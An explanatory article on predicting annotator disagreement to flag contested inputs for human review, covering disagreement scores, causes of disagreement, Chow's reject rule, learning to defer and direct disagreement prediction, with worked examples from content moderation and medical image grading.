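# Predicting annotator disagreement to flag contested inputs and defer to humans

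## What annotator disagreement is and how it is measured

Annotator disagreement is the spread in the labels that several people give to one input. Many systems that classify text or images learn from labels chosen by paid annotators, also called raters, who may read a comment, look at a photograph or compare two answers. Nearly all annotators choose the same label for some inputs, but they split on others. Language technology researchers once treated these splits as noise and now increasingly treat them as information about the input. Disagreement prediction means trying to estimate the split for an input that nobody has labelled yet. A platform could use such estimates to send likely disputes to human moderators, and the developer of an assistant could use them to make it answer divisive questions more cautiously.

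Suppose an editor writes on a Wikipedia discussion page, "Did you even read the article before deleting half of it?" Ten annotators decide whether this is a personal attack, and seven say that it is. Researchers traditionally keep only the majority label, "attack". Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), who collected about ten labels for each of 115,737 Wikipedia comments in *Ex Machina*, point out that this gives a comment that all ten annotators call an attack the same label as one that only six call an attack. They therefore also trained classifiers on the label distribution, which for the comment above is 0.7 for "attack" and 0.3 for "not an attack". When trained on distributions, their best network ranked comments in an order that had a correlation of 0.68 with their order by share of attack votes, compared with 0.59 for the same kind of network trained on majority labels. The network trained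 on distributions was also slightly better at predicting the majority label.

### Four disagreement scores

A label distribution must be reduced to a single number before a threshold can be set on it. Here, p denotes the share of annotators who said "attack".

Pairwise disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the distribution differ, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. For the seven-to-three split, the two labels match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so the disagreement is 0.42. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applied this measure to doctors' grades of eye photographs.

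Entropy measures how unpredictable a single randomly drawn label is. The formula multiplies each label's share by the logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign. With base-2 logarithms and two labels, entropy runs from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split).

If "attack" is coded as 1 and "not an attack" as 0, variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) divide the sum of squared distances by one less than the number of annotators, the standard correction for small samples.

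The last score, 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, rises as the annotators approach an even split. It equals twice the minority's share, so a score of 0.60 means that 30% of the annotators dissented. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) uses this score for toxic comments.

| Score | 5 of 10 say "attack" | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
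| Pairwise disagreement | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Variance | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Distance from an even split | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Villate-Castillo and colleagues rejected entropy partly because its values bunch together where disagreement is high. In the table, entropy falls by only 0.12 between an even split and a seven-to-three split, while their score falls by 0.40. The wider spacing makes it easier for a moderator to pick a threshold, but that is its only advantage when there are two labels and panels of equal size, because all four scores then rank comments in the same order.

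The choice of measure matters more on graded scales. On a five-point toxicity scale, annotators might split evenly between 0 and 1 on one comment and between 0 and 4 on another. Entropy and pairwise disagreement are the same for both comments because they ignore the distance between labels, while variance is sixteen times as large for the second. But variance does not cleanly separate two opposed groups from a wide scatter of ratings, so Zhang and Çöltekin add an "opposition index". It is twice the smaller of the shares at the low and high ends of the scale, multiplied by the share of ratings outside the middle. On a three-point scale, the index is 0.8 for ratings of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2, and 0.16 for ratings of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2.

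All these numbers depend on which people happened to answer. If 70% of all potential annotators would call the Wikipedia comment an attack, about 15% of random ten-person panels would return five attack votes or fewer, and another 15% would return nine or ten, so the same comment could look evenly split or nearly settled by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues found that more than ten labels brought little further improvement for their purpose, while Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite advice to use at least 12 to 15 annotators per item. Many datasets have far fewer. The eye photographs that Raghu and colleagues used typically had one to three grades each. A model trained to predict disagreement from so few labels has noisy targets, and part of its measured error is error in those targets.

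Agreement can also be measured across a whole dataset. A common coefficient for this is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The Wikipedia labels have an alpha of 0.45, which is evidence that annotators often disagree but cannot be used to identify the comments they disagree on.

### Why annotators disagree

A seven-to-three split can have different causes. One is ambiguous wording, since sarcasm, metaphor and reported speech can all be read in more than one way. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), which examines tweets for offensiveness, includes the tweet "Who knew a side effect of COVID would be gross incompetence", where a reader has to work out who the target is and whether the writer is joking. Another cause is missing context. A tweet that opens a thread ("Wtaf, a farce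 in three parts:") means little without the rest of the thread, and *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which a reader cannot judge without knowing who wrote it.

Annotators also differ in their values. One comment in Zhang and Çöltekin's data condemns men who use degrading words for their girlfriends, but repeats those words. Three of five annotators called it inoffensive and two called it offensive. Zhang and Çöltekin interpret this as some people giving more weight to the vocabulary and others to the commenter's intent. The two groups may have disagreed even though both understood the comment.

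Vague instructions cause disagreement that has little to do with the input. If a task is to mark places and organisations, annotators could label "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ..." as either one until somebody writes a rule for cities that stand for governments. Some annotators are also careless. In the tweets that Sandri and colleagues studied, an annotator had marked a harmless line about art as offensive.

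How common each cause is depends heavily on the data. A linguist working with Sandri and colleagues assigned a main cause to 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had split three to two or four to one. The cause was subjectivity (which covers values, personal bias and sensitivity to swearing or threats) for about 66% of the tweets, ambiguity for 20% and missing information for 14%. Only 12 tweets were put down to carelessness. These proportions need some caution because the dataset came from a project that had already screened out poor workers, and its topics were covid-19, a US election and Black Lives Matter. The linguist also could not ask the annotators for their reasons, and inferred personal bias largely from how divisive the topic was. Around 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category. Carelessness is more common elsewhere. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey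 of the field, cite a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Different causes of disagreement call for different remedies. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or filtering out annotators who ignore instructions, and improving the instructions or revising the label scheme where labels depend on unstated values and assumptions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) clarified an underspecified set of coding rules and found that agreement among people rose. Better rules can settle what a label is supposed to mean and can require annotators to ignore their own reactions, but they cannot make people with different values find the same sentence equally hurtful.

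For the purposes of escalation, an input is contested if careful, informed annotators would still label it differently. Much observed disagreement does not meet this standard, because more context, clearer rules or more attention would remove it. The cause of disagreement cannot be determined from a disagreement score alone, and experiments are needed to test how well predictors can separate the causes.

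### Disagreement among people and uncertainty in a model

Annotator disagreement is how much people differ over the label for an input, while model uncertainty is how little confidence a model assigns to its own output. Either can be high when the other is low. For example, a classifier trained on thousands of comments like the Wikipedia example may predict, with high confidence and good reason, that half of all annotators will call a new comment an attack. Conversely, every human viewer may label a photograph of a broad smile "happy", while a model splits its probability among several emotions because the camera has added heavy visual noise of a kind absent from the training data.

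Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and remains however many training examples a model sees, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and would shrink with more training data of the right kind. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement among reliable and confident annotators as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is usually described as irreducible, which is true only for a fixed input and a fixed task. Annotators who disagree about a comment may agree once they can read the rest of the thread.

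One way to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is to train several models separately and compare their outputs. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the models' own entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the remainder estimates the epistemic part. If two models both give a comment a 50% chance of being an attack, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model gives another comment a 99% chance and the other gives it 1%, the averaged prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own prediction is nearly certain. The aleatoric part is then about 0.08 bits and the epistemic part about 0.92. A system that used only the averaged prediction would treat the two comments alike.

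Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, built a system on this calculation, using five models and photographs of faces that each had ten human votes. It sends faces with high epistemic uncertainty to human review, reports faces with high aleatoric uncertainty along with their ambiguity, and labels the rest automatically. The system only partly separated the two kinds of uncertainty. Human disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the aleatoric estimate, but also 0.59 with the epistemic estimate, which in theory should be only weakly related to it.

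The meaning of a model's output also depends on its training target. Wulczyn and colleagues note that a model trained on label distributions predicts the share of annotators who would say "attack", whereas a model trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most of them would. These numbers can differ widely. If the true share is 0.7, a ten-person panel returns six or more attack votes about 85% of the time, so an ideal majority-label model would output roughly 0.85. With panels of 101 people, it would output nearly 1, although three people in ten would still disagree. A model can therefore be highly confident in the majority label even when many annotators disagree with it. In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) found correlations of only about 0.2 between this confidence and disagreement,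 even with their better methods.

### What to do with a flagged input, and how to judge the flags

A flagged input can be escalated, meaning sent to human review. A single reviewer's verdict on a comment that divides ten people seven to three is in effect an eleventh vote, while a panel costs more but gives some view of the spread. The system can also abstain, meaning it makes no automatic decision, whether or not a human then takes over. If a platform abstains on a comment and no reviewer is available, the comment will in practice stay up. An assistant can hedge by answering while stating that the matter is disputed, or by setting out several views. The operator can also collect more labels, which helps if the panel was small or careless. If the population really is divided, more labels only measure the division more precisely.

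These responses suit different problems, and a system can have more than one trigger. Villate-Castillo and colleagues' system sends a comment to a moderator if the classifier cannot rule out either label at a chosen error rate, or if the estimated range for annotator disagreement extends beyond a limit the moderators set.

Researchers mostly use three measures to compare triggers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two contested comments have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two clear ones have 0.5 and 0.1. The contested comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a contested and a clear comment, so the AUROC is 0.75. The result depends on what counts as positive. When Inoshita and Ueno tested how well their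 aleatoric estimate picked out high-disagreement faces, its AUROC was 0.93 with the top 20% of faces as positives and 0.84 with the top 50%.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system decides automatically. A platform that flags 200 of every 1,000 comments for human review has a coverage of 80%. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among the automatic decisions, because humans handle the hard cases, so a comparison between two triggers is fair only at equal coverage. The number of errors also depends on the standard used to judge them. If the standard is the majority label, removing the Wikipedia comment counts as correct, and the evaluation omits the three dissenting labels, as the training data did.

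Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. AUROC does not measure it, because halving every score would make calibrated probabilities wrong without changing the ranking. For disagreement, the observed frequencies are shares of annotator votes. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of tweets that leave part of an argument unstated, tests calibration by checking whether, for example, a tweet with a score of 0.6 received about three votes out of five. Calibration alone is also not enough, because a model that assigned every comment the average share of attack votes would be well calibrated overall but useless for deciding which comments to flag.

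Researchers hold four main views on which signal should trigger escalation. One is that a system should escalate when the expected loss from its best automatic action is high, regardless of how much people disagree. Raghu and colleagues instead train a model directly on disagreement scores and select the cases with the highest predicted scores. A third approach, prominent in the work Xu and Jurgens survey, is to predict the labels of particular annotators or groups, so a reviewer can see who would object as well as how many. Nakamura and colleagues propose having several language models label the same text and sending people the texts that the models label differently.

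## The case for escalating by the expected cost of error

If a platform receives a million comments a day and its moderators can read ten thousand, it must choose which 1% they see. One view is that they should see the comments where the best automatic action is likely to be wrong and the mistake would be serious. The expected cost of the best automatic action is called the decision risk, and on this view annotator disagreement matters only if it changes that risk.

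Suppose nineteen of twenty annotators read a comment as a joke and one reads it as a real threat. The disagreement score is low, but a moderator should probably look at the comment, because leaving up a real threat could do great harm. If twenty annotators split evenly over whether a sarcastic comment is rude, the score is at its maximum, but either decision would do little harm.

The best argument for escalating by expected cost is that any other ranking wastes review time. Suppose a moderator reads comment A, where the automatic action has an expected cost of 0.2, and skips comment B, where it has an expected cost of 0.8. Reading B instead would take no more time and would lower the expected total cost by 0.6. A platform that ranks comments by disagreement will miss swaps like this whenever disagreement and expected cost rank the comments differently.

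### Chow's rule

The rule behind this view comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned a cost to each possible outcome in advance and derived the system with the lowest expected cost, allowing it to reject a character (decline to name it).

In content moderation, let p be the probability that a post is toxic. Suppose leaving up a toxic post costs 5, removing a harmless one costs 1, and human review costs 0.5 and always gives the right answer. The expected cost is 5p for leaving the post up and 1 − p for removing it. These are equal at p = 1/6, where the best automatic action switches from leaving to removing. Review has the lowest expected cost when both 5p and 1 − p are more than 0.5, which means p is between 0.1 and 0.5.

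| p | Leave (5p) | Remove (1 − p) | Review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Leave |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Leave or review |
| 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Remove or review |
| 0.70 | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Remove |

Review therefore saves money only when p is between 0.1 and 0.5, and it saves the most at p = 1/6. If p is also the share of annotators who would call the post toxic, a post that divides them evenly has p = 0.5, so reviewing it saves nothing. Posts with p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 have the same disagreement score, but reviewing the first saves 0.3, while reviewing the second loses 0.3.

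The band depends on the costs. If missing a threat costs 50 instead of 5, the band starts at p = 0.01 and includes the comment that one annotator in twenty took for a threat. In general, if leaving up a toxic post costs a, removing a harmless one costs b and review costs r, the band runs from r/a to 1 − r/b. It exists only if r is below ab/(a + b), which is 0.83 in the original example, where a = 5.

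With equal costs of 1 for both mistakes, the band runs from r to 1 − r and is centred on an even split. This is the usual form of Chow's rule, which accepts the most likely label only if its probability is at least 1 − r. Ranking posts by decision risk then gives the same order as ranking them by disagreement. The two rankings differ only if some mistakes cost more than others, or if p differs from the share of annotators.

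Chow (1970) showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* that the error rate can be calculated directly from the rejection rates at different thresholds. In the equal-cost case, inputs at the threshold have the same known chance of error, so tightening the threshold slightly removes errors at a known rate. But this depends on the probabilities being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the moderation example, a classifier might assign p = 0.08 to a group of posts of which 15% are toxic. The rule would leave them all up at an average cost of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for review.

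### Selective classification

An operator may not know how much harm a mistake does but usually knows how many comments the moderators can read. Chow's 1957 paper also covers this case, where the aim is the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Researchers now call this selective classification. A program ranks inputs by uncertainty, classifies the least uncertain ones up to a chosen coverage, and abstains on the rest.

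The usual way to judge the ranking is a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the automatic decisions against coverage. Suppose a classifier labels ten comments, ranked from most to least uncertain, and gets the first, second and fifth wrong. At full coverage the error rate is 30%. If it abstains on the two most uncertain comments, coverage falls to 80% and one of the remaining eight labels is wrong, an error rate of 12.5%. If it abstains on the five most uncertain, no errors remain. With an uninformative ranking, the error rate would stay near 30% on average at every coverage.

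The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. This number can be misleading because it averages over coverage levels that no platform would use. The standard version also counts every error equally, so missing a threat counts the same as wrongly deleting a joke.

Abstaining is not always worth it. In *GCUL*, Fan, Zhang and Chen (2026) classify the emotions in a text without fixing the coverage in advance. They look for a region of the model's internal representation where misclassified and ambiguous texts cluster, and relabel that region as uncertain. They also derive a condition under which rejection can have a net benefit, which an operator can check before deployment. The requirement that r stay below 0.83 serves the same purpose in the moderation example.

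### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every review, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is inaccurate on melanomas without pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

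Their method, learning to defer, trains the model on the results of the whole system. For each training example the model produces a prediction and a decision on whether to pass. If it does not pass, its own prediction is final and the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) depends on that prediction. If it passes, the human's recorded decision is final and the loss depends on that instead. With s = 1 for a pass and s = 0 otherwise, the loss on one example is

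(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (human's loss).

Training cannot change the human, so only the model adapts. Madras and colleagues prove that learning with a fixed rejection penalty is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every example, as it would be for a reviewer who is never wrong. Their simplest version sets two thresholds on an existing classifier's score and passes everything between them to the human, like the band from 0.1 to 0.5. A more flexible version uses the input as well as the score to decide when to pass, so the model can learn which kinds of case the human handles badly.

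Reviewer error narrows the band considerably. The cost function in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes both a fixed cost and the cost of the reviewer's mistakes. If moderators get 10% of posts wrong at random, a review costs 0.5 plus a tenth of the cost of a mistake, or 0.5 + 0.1 × (5p + 1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.4p. Review then has the lowest expected cost only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.29, so an evenly split post is well outside the band.

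Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, made the method easier to train. The number of mistakes made by the combined system is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise a smoother loss in its place. Their network has one output for each label and an extra output for "defer", and it turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Write q for these probabilities, y for the correct label and m for the human's recorded decision. The loss on one example is

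−log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the human was right and 0 if not. The left-hand term falls as the network puts more probability on the correct label. The other term falls as it puts more on "defer", but only counts in examples where the human was right. On examples where the human was wrong, the network therefore has nothing to gain from deferring.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with no limits on the model or the data, minimizing this loss gives the best possible rule, which is to defer when the human is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's top label. For example, suppose the true probability that a post is "toxic" is 0.7 and the reviewer is right 90% of the time on similar posts. Minimizing the loss gives outputs of 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 for "toxic", 0.3/1.9 = 0.16 for "not toxic" and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for "defer", so the system defers. If the reviewer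 is right only 60% of the time, the outputs become 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system predicts "toxic".

The obvious alternative is to train one model for the task and another to predict when the human is right, then compare their confidence. In an image test with a simulated human and only 2,000 training examples, Mozannar and Sontag's system was right 70.12% of the time, against 62.33% for this alternative. The gain was much smaller when the task was to sort 24,783 tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. With a simulated reviewer who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, their system scored 92.91% and the alternative scored 92.42%.

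The tweet experiment also showed that judging a system by its total errors can hide unequal error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. This gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. The gap rose to 0.449 when the confidence comparison divided the tweets between the classifier and the reviewer. The loss used by Madras and colleagues can include a penalty for unequal error rates, but a platform has to decide how heavily to weight that penalty.

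Learning to defer also needs data that platforms may not have. Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, notes that many methods require every expert's decision on every training example, and that most ignore how many cases people can handle. The methods struggle when inputs change after training. Reviewers also join and leave over time, a problem that *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses.

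### Evidence from content moderation

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked which comments moderators should read when they can read only a fixed share. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and a million comments from news sites. One strategy sent moderators the comments with the highest predicted toxicity p, a common practice on platforms. The other sent those with the highest p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. The simulated moderators were always right and could read between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

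The combined system's accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy plus the share of comments reviewed times the "review efficiency", which is the proportion of reviewed comments that the classifier got wrong. If a classifier is 92% accurate, 10% of comments are reviewed, and the classifier got 30% of those wrong, the combined accuracy is 95%. Kivlichan and colleagues report that ranking by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points and the combined system's AUROC by about 0.01. On Wikipedia comments, switching to this ranking improved the AUROC more than any change of model.

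The advantage did not hold at every review capacity. Ranking by toxicity gave higher plain accuracy once moderators could read more than about 10% of the Wikipedia comments. On the news comments, the threshold was about 5% for models with ordinary training. In that dataset, 2.5% of comments were toxic, compared with 9.6% on Wikipedia. Kivlichan and colleagues think toxicity ranking probably did better at higher capacities because false alarms outnumbered missed toxic comments, so a moderator who reads far enough down the ranking catches most of the errors.

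The experiment is good evidence for reviewing comments the classifier is unsure about before those it is confident are toxic, but weaker evidence for escalating by expected cost rather than by disagreement. The score p(1 − p) gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, and if p is the share of annotators who would say "toxic", it is exactly half the pairwise disagreement. If missing a toxic comment costs 5 and wrongly flagging a harmless one costs 1, the decision risk peaks at p = 1/6. Kivlichan and colleagues did not test a ranking with unequal costs.

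A classifier can also be wrong about a comment because its training data contained nothing similar, and its output probability may not show this. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by combining two signals. The first is 1 minus the probability of the most likely label, and the second is how unusual the model's internal representation of the text is compared with the training data. For familiar texts, the hybrid score uses only the first signal. For unfamiliar ones, it takes a weighted average of the text's ranks on both.

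They compared areas under the risk-coverage curve on five toxicity datasets, with two language models and three measures of unfamiliarity. The hybrid had a smaller area than the probability alone in 25 of 30 comparisons, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. On one dataset, the area was 27.2 for the probability, 11.8 for unfamiliarity and 11.3 for the hybrid. On a set of tweets containing hate speech and offensive language, the same model and measure gave 887, 913 and 878. Checking for unfamiliar text can therefore improve greatly on the probability alone for some datasets, but only slightly, if at all, for others.

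Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, assign a cost to escalation. A language model decides whether content breaks a rule, and can also answer that the evidence or the rule is inconclusive. A small classifier then estimates the chance that this decision is correct, using the model's output probabilities, its stated confidence and any "inconclusive" answer. Low-scoring cases go to a human. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with unclear evidence to senior reviewers, and using cases with an unclear rule to improve the policy.

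On a text dataset, the classifier distinguished right from wrong decisions better than the usual uncertainty scores for all seven language models tested. The AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini but only from 0.905 to 0.906 for GPT-4o. On 1,500 short videos, it beat the best of the usual scores for only three of nine models.

The reported savings are less convincing because they count each caught error twice. Bachar and colleagues estimated that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. For GPT-4o-mini on text, they report a cost of $38 with their method, $132 with the best of the usual scores and $127 if the platform trusts every answer. But their formula charges only for missed errors and then also subtracts the cost of each caught one. The $127 corresponds to 135 errors at about $0.94 each. The $38 implies that reviewers caught roughly 95 of them in 148 reviews.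 Without the double counting, the 40 missed errors and the reviews would together cost about $127, the same as no review at all.

Chow's rule explains why the saving disappears. For a yes-or-no decision where both mistakes cost the same, the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time, so its expected cost is at most half an error. If the probabilities are accurate, a review that costs 0.64 of an error is always expected to cost more than it saves. For review to be worthwhile, it would have to cost less, or one kind of mistake would have to be much worse than the other.

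### Contested inputs without a correct label

The main objection to the cost view is that all these losses compare a decision with a correct label, and a contested comment may not have one. Kivlichan and colleagues assume a moderator who always finds the right answer, and Bachar and colleagues need ground-truth decisions to train their classifier. If the majority label is treated as the truth when annotators split seven to three on a comment, a reviewer who sides with the three is counted as wrong. Villate-Castillo and colleagues argue that inherently subjective tasks such as toxicity detection need a different approach.

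Oddly, this means that learning to defer can keep contested comments from human reviewers. Suppose the training label and the reviewer's verdict both come from people picked at random from the same population, and the classifier has learned the true shares. On the seven-to-three comment, the answer "attack" matches the label with probability 0.7. The reviewer matches it with probability 0.58, the chance that two random people agree. Mozannar and Sontag's rule therefore doesn't send the comment to the reviewer. The same happens with any uneven split, because the chance that two random people agree is never higher than the share who pick the most popular label. A contested comment reaches a human only if that person knows something the annotators did not, or if the classifier has misjudged the shares.

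Defenders of the cost view can reply that p could be the share of a chosen population who would call a post a violation, rather than the probability of a hidden truth. Kivlichan and colleagues already describe each label as a draw from the annotation process. The platform could choose the population, such as trained moderators who apply its written policy or regular users of a forum. Then 5p is the cost of leaving the post up, counted over the people who see a violation, and 1 − p is the cost of removing it, counted over those who do not. The platform should still remove a post once more than one person in six would call it a violation, and it can do so without deciding who is right.

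This reply works for choosing between automatic actions, but it weakens the case for review. Setting the loss from a review at 0.5 assumed that the review eliminates any chance of a mistake. If 30% of the population would certainly call a post a violation, a moderator's verdict does not change that share. Removing the post has an expected loss of 0.7 with or without the review, and the review adds 0.5.

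Review can still be worthwhile if the classifier is unsure of the share. Suppose the share is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.48. Leaving the post up costs 1.25 on average, and removing it costs 0.75. If a panel large enough to reveal the share reviewed the post first, the platform would leave it up at 0.02, at a cost of 0.10, and remove it at 0.48, at a cost of 0.52. The average is 0.31, so the panel is worth up to 0.44. For a post whose share is certainly 0.25, removal also costs 0.75, but a panel is worth nothing. On this reading, escalation is justified only when the platform is unsure how many people would object and different answers would lead to different actions.

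The choice of population can also reverse the decision. If 10% of all users but 40% of the group a post targets would call it a violation, the cost rule leaves the post up when p is measured over all users and removes it when p is measured over the targeted group. Two platforms with the same classifier and the same costs could therefore both follow the rule and reach opposite decisions.

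## The case for predicting disagreement directly from the input

Chow's rule and learning to defer both depend on the chance that a decision is wrong, which is hard to define when informed people disagree about the right label. Another approach is to train a model to predict the disagreement score directly from the text or image, without having to determine which label is right. The main argument for this approach is that the model is trained only to predict disagreement, whereas a classifier is trained to predict labels and provides information about disagreement only as a by-product.

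### Deciding how many people to ask

*CrowdVerge* (Gurari and Grauman, 2017) predicted whether ten people would give the same answer to a question about an image. Blind people send such questions to online services, for example to find out what is in a bottle, and paid workers reply. A service that collects the same number of answers for every question pays for redundant answers when people agree and may miss valid ones when they differ.

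The study used 461,360 questions about images, most of them asked by sighted people, with ten answers to each. It counted the crowd as agreeing if at least nine answers matched exactly after some text cleaning, which allows for one careless worker. People agreed on 53% of the questions overall. For real photographs, the rate was 74% for yes-or-no questions, 49% for questions with numerical answers and 35% for the rest. It was only 20% for the 1,499 questions from blind people, whose photographs were often blurred or badly framed.

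Gurari and Grauman's best model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the length and first two words of the question, and an estimate of how many objects stand out in the photograph. They compared models by average precision, the area under a curve that plots the share of flagged questions that caused disagreement against the share of all disagreements found. On 121,512 test questions about photographs, the random forest scored 27 percentage points higher than a random ranking and 12 points higher than a ranking based on the confidence of a neural network trained to answer the questions. They also trained a neural network of nearly the same design to predict disagreement. It scored three points below the random forest and about nine above the question-answering network. The two networks differed mainly in what they were trained to predict,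 so the training target probably accounts for most of those nine points.

The wording of the question was more useful than the photograph for predicting disagreement. The random forest predicted disagreement most confidently for questions that began with "why", and agreement most confidently for those that began with "what room".

Gurari and Grauman then used the predictions to divide a fixed budget of answers. Every question gets one answer, and those with the highest predicted disagreement get five. An existing service for blind people had averaged 3.3 answers per question, which is enough to give five answers to 57.5% of the questions. In a simulation that drew from the ten stored answers, the system matched the variety that a random division of this budget produced, with 23% fewer answers. That saved 92,180 answers, or about $1,800 at two cents each. On the questions from blind people,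 the saving was 14%.

Crude predictions are good enough for this use because a mistake leads only to a few unnecessary answers or a missed one. There is also no need to distinguish between causes of disagreement. Gurari and Grauman found eight, including poor photographs, subjective questions, human error and synonyms. In most of these cases, someone who wants every valid answer has a reason to ask more people. But a moderator would gain nothing from a flag on an image because half the crowd called the object in it a sofa and the other half called it a couch.

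### Why a classifier can overestimate disagreement

The question-answering network was a fairly weak baseline because it was designed to find one answer. A stronger baseline is uncertainty via classification, in which a developer trains a classifier on full label distributions and then applies a disagreement formula to its output. Raghu and colleagues compare this method with predicting disagreement directly from the input, which they call direct uncertainty prediction.

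Their theorem applies when annotators have information that the model lacks. A doctor who grades a photograph of an eye may also know the patient's age, symptoms and medical history, while the model receives only the photograph. Many different patients could match the same photograph. Let P be the distribution of grades that doctors would give to a particular patient, and let U be the disagreement formula. With unlimited training data, the two methods produce these scores for a photograph:

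Direct score = average of U(P) over all patients who match the photograph

Classifier-based score = U(average of P over all patients who match the photograph)

The methods thus take the same two steps in opposite orders. Suppose a photograph fits two equally likely medical histories. Doctors who can see the history all say "disease" for one and "no disease" for the other, so they never disagree about a patient. The direct score averages the disagreement for each history, 0 and 0, which gives 0. The classifier averages the two label distributions first and predicts 50% for each label, so its pairwise disagreement is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. This is the highest possible value for two labels, even though the labels differ only between patients.

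The direction of the error follows from Jensen's inequality. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. For such a function, the value at an average is at least as high as the average of the values. With two labels, pairwise disagreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of doctors who say "disease". This function is concave, with a value of 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and a maximum of 0.5 at p = 0.5. The two histories have p = 0 and p = 1, so the disagreement on each is 0, but the score computed from their average, p = 0.5, is 0.5. Entropy and variance are also concave, so the classifier-based score can overestimate but never underestimate disagreement on these measures too.

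Raghu and colleagues also calculate the size of the error. For pairwise disagreement, it equals the variance of each label's share across the matching patients, summed over the labels. For example, if 90% of doctors would say "disease" with one history and 30% with the other, the true disagreement is 0.18 or 0.42. If the two histories are equally common, the direct score is the average, 0.30. The classifier predicts 60% "disease", which gives a disagreement of 0.48. The error is 0.18, because each of the two labels has a variance of 0.09.

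The direct score is "unbiased" in the theorem's sense, meaning that it is right on average over patients. It can still be wrong about each one, as the score of 0.30 is for both of these histories. The theorem assumes that the training targets are the true disagreement scores, without the noise from small panels.

Overestimating disagreement harms a ranking only if the error varies between inputs. Raghu and colleagues give an example in which it varies a great deal. Points on a line come from two bell curves centred at −1 and 1, and the label is the curve that a point came from. The model is given a point's distance from zero but not its side. At zero, either curve is equally likely, and the disagreement is 0.5. Two units away, the nearer curve is almost certainly the source, and the disagreement is about 0.04. Without the side, a classifier gives each curve a 50% chance everywhere, so its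 disagreement score is always 0.5 and cannot rank the points. A model that predicts disagreement directly can recover the true score exactly, because points at equal distances on either side have the same disagreement. In simulations with more curves and dimensions, direct models had AUROCs of 0.746, 0.712 and 0.634, compared with 0.691, 0.620 and 0.560 for classifiers.

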